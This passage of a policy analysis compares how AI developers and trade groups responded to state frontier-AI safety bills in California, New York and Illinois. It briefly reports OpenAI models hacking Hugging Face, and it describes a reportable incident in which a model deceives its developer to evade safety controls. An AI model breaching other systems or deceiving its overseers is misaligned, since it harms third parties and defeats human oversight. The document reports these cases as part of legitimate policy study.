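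Wiener's account of the letter was nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a new state board, but not to the tests or the shutdown capability. The claim about prior commitments holds for the core of the bill, since the White House and Seoul commitments already included testing models, securing their weights, publishing a framework and withholding models that were too dangerous. Anthropic, which had no reason to overpraise the bill in July, described the required protocols as similar in spirit to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

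Wiener's claim doesn't hold for the rest of the bill. The developers had not promised to hire an auditor every year, report incidents to a prosecutor within three days or build a shutdown capability, and the customer checks were also new. Even the core requirements differed from the pledges in more than legal force. The Seoul text left each company to set its own thresholds, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide what was reasonable.

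A developer that objected only to the additions could have asked the legislature to remove them and enact the core, which is roughly what Anthropic did. Google's "oppose unless amended" position implies that it would have tolerated some version of the bill, though the label doesn't show how much of the core that version would have kept. Wiener's reading looks strong for OpenAI, which proposed no amendments in its letter, and for the Chamber of Commerce, which denied that any could help.

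A company could oppose the bill while fully intending to keep its promises, because the law would take away its freedom to revise them and create the risk that a court would misjudge a sensible decision. Resistance to the bill therefore doesn't show that the promises were insincere, but it does show resistance to being bound by them. The Markup reports that Wiener told legislators the duties had to be compulsory because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they will face.

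### Could a different binding law have met the objections?

A purely voluntary version of SB 1047 would have answered almost every complaint about the bill, since companies could have ignored whatever they disliked. An objector's willingness to accept a voluntary version is therefore weak evidence that it opposed binding rules in general. It is more informative to ask whether the objector would have accepted a different binding bill, and how much less binding that bill would have had to be.

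OpenAI objected to SB 1047 as a state law because it wanted federal policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. A federal statute containing every duty in SB 1047 would have met this objection, as would a voluntary pledge, so the objection by itself is not evidence that OpenAI opposed binding law. The federal measures it supported at the time are better evidence of its position. Kwon's letter named three bills in Congress: one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one to widen access to research computing, and one for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required frontier developers to do anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for government intervention in testimony to Congress, and the company asked for mandatory federal rules in 2026. But in August 2024, its federal alternative consisted of voluntary commitments, an executive order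 and bills to build government capacity.

The Chamber of Commerce openly used developers' voluntary commitments as an argument against the binding law. It told legislators that a national approach was preferable, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. Anthropic also preferred federal action in principle, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and sided with SB 1047.

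OpenAI's related worry, that companies would leave California, was weaker. As Wiener replied, the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not have exempted a company.

**Liability for what others do.** In its September request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to liability "regardless of culpability". Its floor alert compared developers to engine designers held responsible for any dangerous vehicle that someone later builds around their engine. GovTech reported that Meta complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers". These objections did not match the final text well. Under that text, a developer was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and only for harm that its own work had caused or materially enabled. The Chamber had a better point when it asked whether releasing a model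 could ever be reasonable if the developer can't exclude misuse by a third party. The bill set out what courts should consider but left that question open, and a cautious lawyer might well have worried about it.

A binding law with no liability for misuse, such as one that required only published frameworks and honest reporting, would have answered the objection. But developers disagreed about liability. Trade associations called the provision untenable, while Anthropic made it the centre of its own proposal and wanted to keep it more than any other. Anthropic argued that a model, unlike a laptop, can be trained to refuse to help a terrorist, so its maker has a duty to try. Aversion to liability may therefore explain much of the industry's opposition, but it can't explain Anthropic's.

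Anthropic's central complaint was that SB 1047 allowed enforcement before harm. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sued a developer for large penalties because its protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought regulators would often be wrong about which precautions worked. It wrote that its own framework had turned out to be full of ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. Anthropic drafted an alternative binding text that it would accept. In its July letter, it offered to accept liability after a catastrophe in exchange for less enforcement beforehand, though under its proposal the state could still have punished a company that published no protocol or lied about it.

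That proposal would have gone well beyond a pledge by binding developers, but it would also have kept the state from judging safety until after a disaster. This fits the graded version of the bindingness explanation, in which Anthropic in 2024 would accept binding rules up to roughly an enforceable duty to publish and follow a framework. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 a year later, it still faulted SB 1047 for its "prescriptive technical mandates".

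Meta argued that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests in the bill. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, likewise told Newsom that standards for measuring the risk of misuse did not exist. But about a month before its letter, Meta had promised at Seoul to assess its models for severe risks and define thresholds for them, so immature science evidently did not prevent a voluntary promise to test. The two positions are consistent if Meta was willing to attempt a difficult measurement but not to be fined for getting it wrong. In that case, Meta objected to the penalty, which amounts to objecting that the rules were binding. SB 1047 already removed part of the difficulty by letting developers choose their tests, though a court could still later find their choice unreasonable.

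**Open models.** Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and it argued that developers would stop doing this if they were held responsible for every later use. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made similar arguments. By August part of this concern no longer applied, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and a company that spent enough on fine-tuning another developer's model became responsible for the result. The original developer was still responsible for less expensive modifications. Exempting those modifications would have met the rest of the objection while leaving companies with closed models fully bound. Meta's business model therefore explains some of its opposition that the bill's binding force and the type of harm do not.

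NetChoice (2024), another technology trade association, called the harms in the bill "theoretical" and said that nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties. It wanted the law to regulate misuse instead of development. A law against misuse would bind users but not developers. No redraft of a law on catastrophic risk would satisfy someone who thinks the risk is imaginary. The objection also fits poorly with the harm-type explanation, because NetChoice was attacking the bill for dealing with catastrophe at all.

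Other complaints were about details. Anthropic and the Chamber of Commerce objected to the identity checks for cloud customers, and Anthropic wanted 15 days instead of three to report an incident. The legislature could have conceded these points and still passed a binding law on catastrophic risk.

The August amendments made the bill less binding without changing its subject. If the severity of enforcement had been the main obstacle, some opponents should have softened their positions, and Anthropic did. The Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that the changes touched on "certain concerns" but still opposed the bill, as did SIIA, which had already argued in May for leaving the matter to the federal government. OpenAI wrote its letter of opposition about six days after the amendments. The weaker bill may still have been too strong for these opponents. But no amendment to a state bill could have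 met their main arguments, so it is difficult to identify any state law on catastrophic risk that they would have accepted in 2024.

### The veto

Newsom's reasons were different from the developers'. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. The Chamber of Commerce had also made the point about size, but it probably wasn't what motivated the developers, who had accepted a threshold based on a model's power in the White House commitments.

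Newsom's objection to the bill's threshold is the only major one that a voluntary version would not have resolved, because a pledge with the same threshold would have missed the same small models and given the public the same false reassurance. A binding law that classified models by their capabilities would have resolved it. Newsom did not ask for voluntary rules, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He also rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government, which had been OpenAI's principal argument. Industry lobbying may still have influenced him, but his veto message isn't enough to establish whether it did.

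In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this advice while the legislature could still act on it.

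## Does Anthropic's support for SB 53 refute the claim?

After vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which recommended in June 2025 that California require more transparency from frontier developers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

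That endorsement refutes the simple claim that developers resist any binding rule. SB 53 carries fines, and Anthropic urged the legislature to pass it while the bill could still fail. But the graded version of the claim is consistent with developers accepting weakly binding rules, so the endorsement tests it only if SB 53 binds companies fairly tightly.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights and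 the use of outside assessors. The bill doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company has to explain its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully raise a threshold that one of its models was about to cross.

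Other duties give the company less discretion. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if harm has already occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who work on that risk if they report serious dangers or breaches of the law.

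Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* confirms that the law adds no liability for harms that AI systems cause, so victims gain no new grounds to sue.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable care", which a court could judge | The developer's own framework |
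| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
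| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent threat | After any violation, even a harmless one |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on catastrophic risk |

SB 53 is stricter than its predecessor on one point, because it lets California fine a developer that has hurt nobody. But the $1 million fine is small, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

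Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. Wiener had said much the same about SB 1047, with less justification. SB 53 dropped most of the SB 1047 requirements that developers had never promised to meet, though it still went beyond their promises by requiring reports to a state agency and protecting whistleblowers. Because SB 53 comes closer than SB 1047 to only making existing promises legally binding, it is the better test of whether developers object to binding obligations in themselves.

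### How the legislature softened the bill

SB 53 was stronger when it first went through the Assembly committee, which passed it 10 to 0. The committee's later analysis lists the changes that the legislature then made to meet opponents' concerns:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- A requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for the full set of duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
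- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature instead.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so outside testers and auditors have none under the bill.
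- False statements became lawful if a company made them reasonably and in good faith.
- Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves.

The last of these amendments date from 5 September. Anthropic announced its support on 8 September, so it endorsed a bill with no audit requirement and a maximum fine one-tenth of the original. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, later said the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". This shows that Anthropic took part in the negotiations, but not which changes it wanted or whether it would have endorsed the stronger version.

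### Why Anthropic wanted a binding rule

Anthropic argued that voluntary practice might not survive competition. Several developers already published frameworks and reports on their models' risks. But as models grow more powerful, a company that tests or discloses less can save money and release sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to "dial back" their own programs. A law removes that temptation for every covered company by making disclosure "mandatory, not optional".

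The bindingness explanation assumes that a company values its freedom to withdraw a promise. According to Anthropic's argument, a company can lose more from its rivals' freedom to withdraw than it gains from its own. It would then want enforcement for the same reason parties to a contract do, even if it were not unusually public-spirited.

However, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so the law required little change from Anthropic and would require more from a less careful competitor. On liability, the law required less than Anthropic had offered in July 2024. Anthropic did give up the ability to break or abandon its framework quietly.

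Anthropic also asked, unsuccessfully, for developers to disclose more detail about their tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. That power would have been close to the one the legislature had just taken from the Attorney General. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to restore the audit. It told legislators that SB 53 put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, but without the audit, verification is mostly left to whistleblowers, journalists and the Attorney General.

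### What the other developers did

OpenAI took a different route. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 but did not name SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate its models.

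The proposal would have let a developer meet a compulsory state duty just by signing an agreement it was free to decline, and California would have had nothing of its own to enforce. The letter is the clearest evidence from the SB 53 debate for the bindingness explanation. Lehane did have a respectable argument for the proposal. Federal evaluators can run tests that need classified information, which California can't, and duplicate paperwork makes nobody safer. SB 53 accepted a narrow version of the argument about duplication by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's.

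In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules". Anthropic stated the same preference for federal law when it endorsed SB 53, so that preference alone can't explain OpenAI's stance.

Sources differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that surveyed developers' positions in November 2025, lists OpenAI, Meta and xAI as having no public stance on the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against it. Both can be right, because a company can lobby without registering a position, and OpenAI is not on the committee's list of opponents.

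Google opposed the bill through TechNet, according to the Future of Life Institute. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended" and sent a joint letter. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, but the joint letter discusses the text of 5 September, so its three signatories still opposed the softened bill.

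They complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They thought existing whistleblower law was sufficient, and they wanted the bill to exempt developers from responsibility for models that others had substantially modified. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking Newsom to exempt smaller developers.

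A year earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had said that no amount of fine-tuning could repair SB 1047. For SB 53 it listed repairs, none of which would have made the law voluntary. This is what the graded version of the claim predicts as a bill becomes weaker. It also suggests that the Chamber would accept very little binding obligation, since a duty to follow one's own framework, with a fine of at most $1 million, was still too much.

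After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* cites this as evidence that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort". That reading is generous to Meta, which gave up nothing by praising a law that had already passed, and whose praise may help make a mild law the model for others. The praise is therefore much weaker evidence of Meta's position than Anthropic's earlier endorsement is of Anthropic's.

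OpenAI's change of position in August 2026 is more substantial. A month after its models hacked Hugging Face, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to add to it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, and to set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. SB 53 appears not to require developers to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe.

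Statute would fix the content of these duties, and OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepted only rules it could rewrite would not ask for such duties. But the request is imperfect evidence. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he said they might also be necessary. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the legislative session was in its last days and that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor its models if the amendments failed.

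### Does a self-written standard bind anyone?

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and a year later OpenAI wanted to add to the law. Taken at face value, this refutes the claim that developers accept only voluntary obligations. The counterargument is that SB 53 holds developers to standards they choose themselves, so supporting it is hardly different from making a voluntary commitment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) states this reply best, although it criticizes the law rather than the developers' motives. It argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant. A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and the law doesn't require it to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already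 on the market. Since nobody checks compliance systematically, enforcement will tend to reach only egregious cases.

All of this applies only to the framework, which is one part of the law. California, not the developer, decides which incidents must be reported and how quickly, which employees can speak out, and what counts as a false statement. These rules are binding in the ordinary sense. They are also mild, and Anthropic had already asked for one of them in 2024, when it wanted 15 days to report an incident.

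A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, gives some idea of how the framework duty works in practice. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk "high", the first time it had given any model that rating. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the safety commitments in its framework, which SB 53 had made legally binding five weeks earlier. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that this one lacked, and conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, responded that OpenAI was blaming the wording because it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

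OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, and was now explaining what the rule meant. A regulator's rule can be ambiguous too, but a regulator doesn't gain from the ambiguity. Still, with SB 53 in force, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. The framework duty is therefore more binding than a pledge, but less binding than a standard that someone else sets.

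Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 therefore does not refute a weaker form of the claim, that developers may accept legal force as long as they keep control of the standard. But the endorsement is equally compatible with a willingness to accept much more. Evidence from after the law took effect could help decide between these two explanations. If developers removed commitments from their frameworks once breaking them became illegal, that would suggest they had valued the freedom to depart from the commitments more than their content. Better evidence would be a developer's position on a bill that kept SB 53's duties but had a public body decide what a framework must contain.

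### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to supplying that evidence. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two texts cover the same subject but differ in who sets the standard. The table compares the version passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

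| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable" protections and "appropriate" safeguards | The developer's own framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
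| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 72 hours, mostly only after harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a developer | The Attorney General can seek them | No mention |
| Outside audit | None | None |

Like SB 1047, the June text let a court judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban on release under "strict liability". That label is misleading because a developer could have argued in its defense that the risk was reasonable.

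Published accounts disagree about audits. The June bill would not have required them, although eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that it would. The version that the New York State Senate received in March 2025 referred to an audit report, but that reference was gone by the time the bill passed, so the later rewrite had no audit duty to remove. The amended statute requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, as SB 53 does, but it does not require them to use outside assessors.

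Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that in December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes, according to two people who had seen her draft. One of them said that SB 53 was meant to be a floor and would now become the ceiling. The legislature then negotiated some differences from SB 53 in the final law. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, set a higher fine for repeat violations and created a developer-funded office within its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with this office before it operates a frontier model in the state, but this is a registration requirement and doesn't let the office decide whether the model is safe.

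The rewrite even widened the law in places. It lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to just over 50. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) that the new text also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. These changes matter less than they seem to, because the amended law imposes no duty to avoid the harm it defines.

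The sponsors backed the June text, and most of organised industry opposed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Meta fought the bill through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and a group with ties to Google also opposed it. The survey records no position from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. It predates the rewrite, so it doesn't show which developers preferred the new version. Lapowsky reports heavy lobbying by groups linked to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and one of her sources guessed that a super PAC's attack on Bores had frightened the governor. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

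Two of Lapowsky's details complicate the natural conclusion that industry opposed an outside standard and got a self-written one instead. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Governor Hochul, who was supposedly obeying the lobby, went beyond what the group was asking for. The rewrite also changed the standard, the ban on release and the size of the fines all at once, so even if a developer openly preferred the new text, we could not tell which change it cared about.

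Gounardes has since proposed two of the missing pieces in separate bills, both introduced on 15 May 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. Illinois enacted this type of audit requirement in July. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would leave the rest of the RAISE Act unchanged and have the new state office set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A developer that supported only the verification bill would accept a check on its compliance but keep control of the standard. Supporting S10456 would mean giving up that control, which no developer had to do to endorse SB 53.

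## What happens when two binding bills differ in one feature?

The earlier California and New York bills differed in too many ways to show which feature a developer cared about. Bills in two other states allowed narrower comparisons in 2026. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic took sides on competing bills in the same session, and the bills differed most sharply on whether victims of a catastrophe could sue the developer. In Massachusetts, one bill contained both a compliance audit and an independent evaluation. OpenAI would accept an audit but objected to the evaluation, while Anthropic backed the whole proposal.

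All of these bills dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, and each would have changed binding law. If a developer supported one and opposed another, neither the type of harm nor the bills' legal force can easily explain the difference.

### Three bills in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed the much stricter SB 3261 a day earlier. In May she introduced SB 315, which became law.

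| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Optional, as a condition of the liability shield | Required, and good enough to prevent "unreasonable" risk | Required, with thresholds and safeguards left to the developer |
| Release of a dangerous model | No ban | Forbidden if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Compliance audit | None | Yes | Every year from 2028 |
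| Civil penalties | None | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Only for intentional or reckless conduct | No shield | No shield |
| Children's use of chatbots | Not covered | Safety plans and incident reports | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Supported the bill, later disowned the shield | No known position | Supported |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported | Supported |

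SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits over disasters. Suppose a model helps somebody release a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families can sue and argue that a careful developer would have caught the problem. Under SB 3444, if the developer had published a safety framework, followed it before release and published a report on its tests, the families would have lost unless it had caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could still have been liable for 80 deaths but not for 200, because the shield covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage.

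The conditions were easy to meet. A developer that already had a similar framework would have qualified automatically by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Lehane had asked California for nearly the same arrangement in August 2025. OpenAI had signed the EU code and had a federal testing agreement, so it would probably have qualified from the first day.

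SB 3444 itself would have imposed almost no binding obligations. A developer that published nothing would have broken no rule and would only have stayed exposed to lawsuits. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, notes that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. The bill's main effect would have been to weaken existing binding law, which a company that dislikes binding obligations should want.

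OpenAI supported the bill for a while. A spokesperson said in April that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic publicly opposed the bill the same month. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, which did not extend to reckless developers or smaller disasters, but the legal scholars Munis interviewed were nearly as harsh. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called it "pretty indefensible" to offer near-total protection in exchange for such weak requirements.

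By mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor", according to a report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety. The company had been silent about the safe harbor, and some people had mistaken its silence for endorsement.

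That account is hard to accept. The shield is the first operative clause of SB 3444, and most of the remaining text sets out how to qualify for it, so the bill contained little else to support. Public pressure is a likelier reason for the change. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that 90% of the people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI could defend in public than of what it preferred. The bill never left committee, according to its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

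Anthropic's opposition is more informative, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. The bindingness explanation predicts that a developer will welcome relief from a legal duty, but Anthropic opposed it. This was consistent with its position in 2024, when liability after a catastrophe was the part of SB 1047 it most wanted to keep. But Anthropic gave up very little by opposing SB 3444, since experts already thought the bill unlikely to pass and the dispute let Anthropic contrast itself with its closest rival.

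### Anthropic and the stricter bill

In April Anthropic was supporting SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required a framework that, if carried out successfully, "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". It also would have barred large developers from using or deploying a model that posed such a risk. These clauses resemble SB 1047 much more than SB 53, since a developer could not have decided for itself which risks were unreasonable. The bill also provided for outside audits, civil penalties and rulemaking by the Attorney General, according to the official synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026).

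SB 3261 tested whether Anthropic would give up control of the safety standard more directly than anything in the SB 53 debate. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was compatible with accepting legal force only for rules it writes itself, but its support for SB 3261, if sincere, is not.

There is some reason for doubt, because a company can endorse a demanding bill early in a session, expecting the legislature to trim it before anyone votes. Anthropic later supported SB 315, which has neither the ban on deployment nor the requirement that a framework be good enough. Supporting SB 315 was a bigger commitment because that bill was about to pass.

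SB 3261 also covered a present harm. Companies with popular chatbots would have had to plan for risks to children and report deaths and injuries to the Attorney General. Munis writes that developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That may be too strong, because the duties concern planning, publishing and reporting, and the synopsis mentions civil penalties but no new right for families to sue. Anthropic was backing a binding bill that covered both present and catastrophic harms, so its support can't be attributed to the catastrophic part alone. In May the Senate Democrats put chatbot safety in a separate bill, SB 316.

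### The audit that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does. From 1 January 2028, the developer must also hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

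Illinois's audit requirement was the first of its kind in any state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour.

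Anthropic also proposed amendments, as did the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, which addressed a Republican leader's complaint that his next-door neighbour would have qualified. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Anthropic therefore helped shape the final text, though not necessarily the changes that softened it.

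OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April and SB 315 in May. Both were state bills on catastrophic risk that relied on a framework the developer writes. But SB 315 offered no protection from lawsuits and added fines and an annual audit. OpenAI's support for SB 315 suggests that it will accept binding procedural duties even without protection from liability in return.

OpenAI's response to the Illinois bills doesn't show that it is indifferent to liability. SB 315 leaves existing remedies in place and creates no private right to sue over breaches of the Act, so it left OpenAI's liability about the same. The bills show how OpenAI responded to losing a proposed reduction in its liability for catastrophes, but not how it would respond to an increase.

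The two bills also treated federal law differently. SB 3444 would have lapsed as soon as the federal government adopted any "overlapping requirements", however weak. SB 315 lets a developer comply through federal rules only if those rules include incident reporting and independent audits about as strict as its own. OpenAI said it supported SB 315 partly as a step towards a national standard. That goal may have mattered more to OpenAI than the audit, in which case its endorsement shows only that it would tolerate one.

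The comparison between SB 3261 and SB 315 is less useful for understanding OpenAI's position. Of the two, OpenAI endorsed only SB 315, which includes the audit but not the ban on dangerous deployments or the duties about children. OpenAI may have objected to either of these, or it may have waited for the bill that was going to pass. SB 315's unclear origins also complicate the comparison. The newsletter Transformer, which Miller quotes, says SB 315 began as SB 3261. But SB 315 requires incident reports to go to the emergency management agency, as does SB 3312, another of Edly-Allen's bills.

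### The trade associations' objection to auditing

The trade associations continued to oppose the audit after the two companies accepted it. Nearly everything else in SB 315 was already law elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as using the same core template as the California and New York laws, with the audit as the most notable addition. Opposition to SB 315 is therefore fairly good evidence of opposition to the audit in particular.

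NetChoice asked the legislature to reject SB 315 or "at the very least" remove the audit. Bos (2026) argued in her testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that companies would have to hire nonexistent auditors to apply unwritten standards, or risk fines of up to $3 million. She proposed that Illinois first study whether such audits were feasible. TechNet likewise complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Meta and SIIA made a similar complaint against SB 1047, that the science of safety testing was too immature to put into law.

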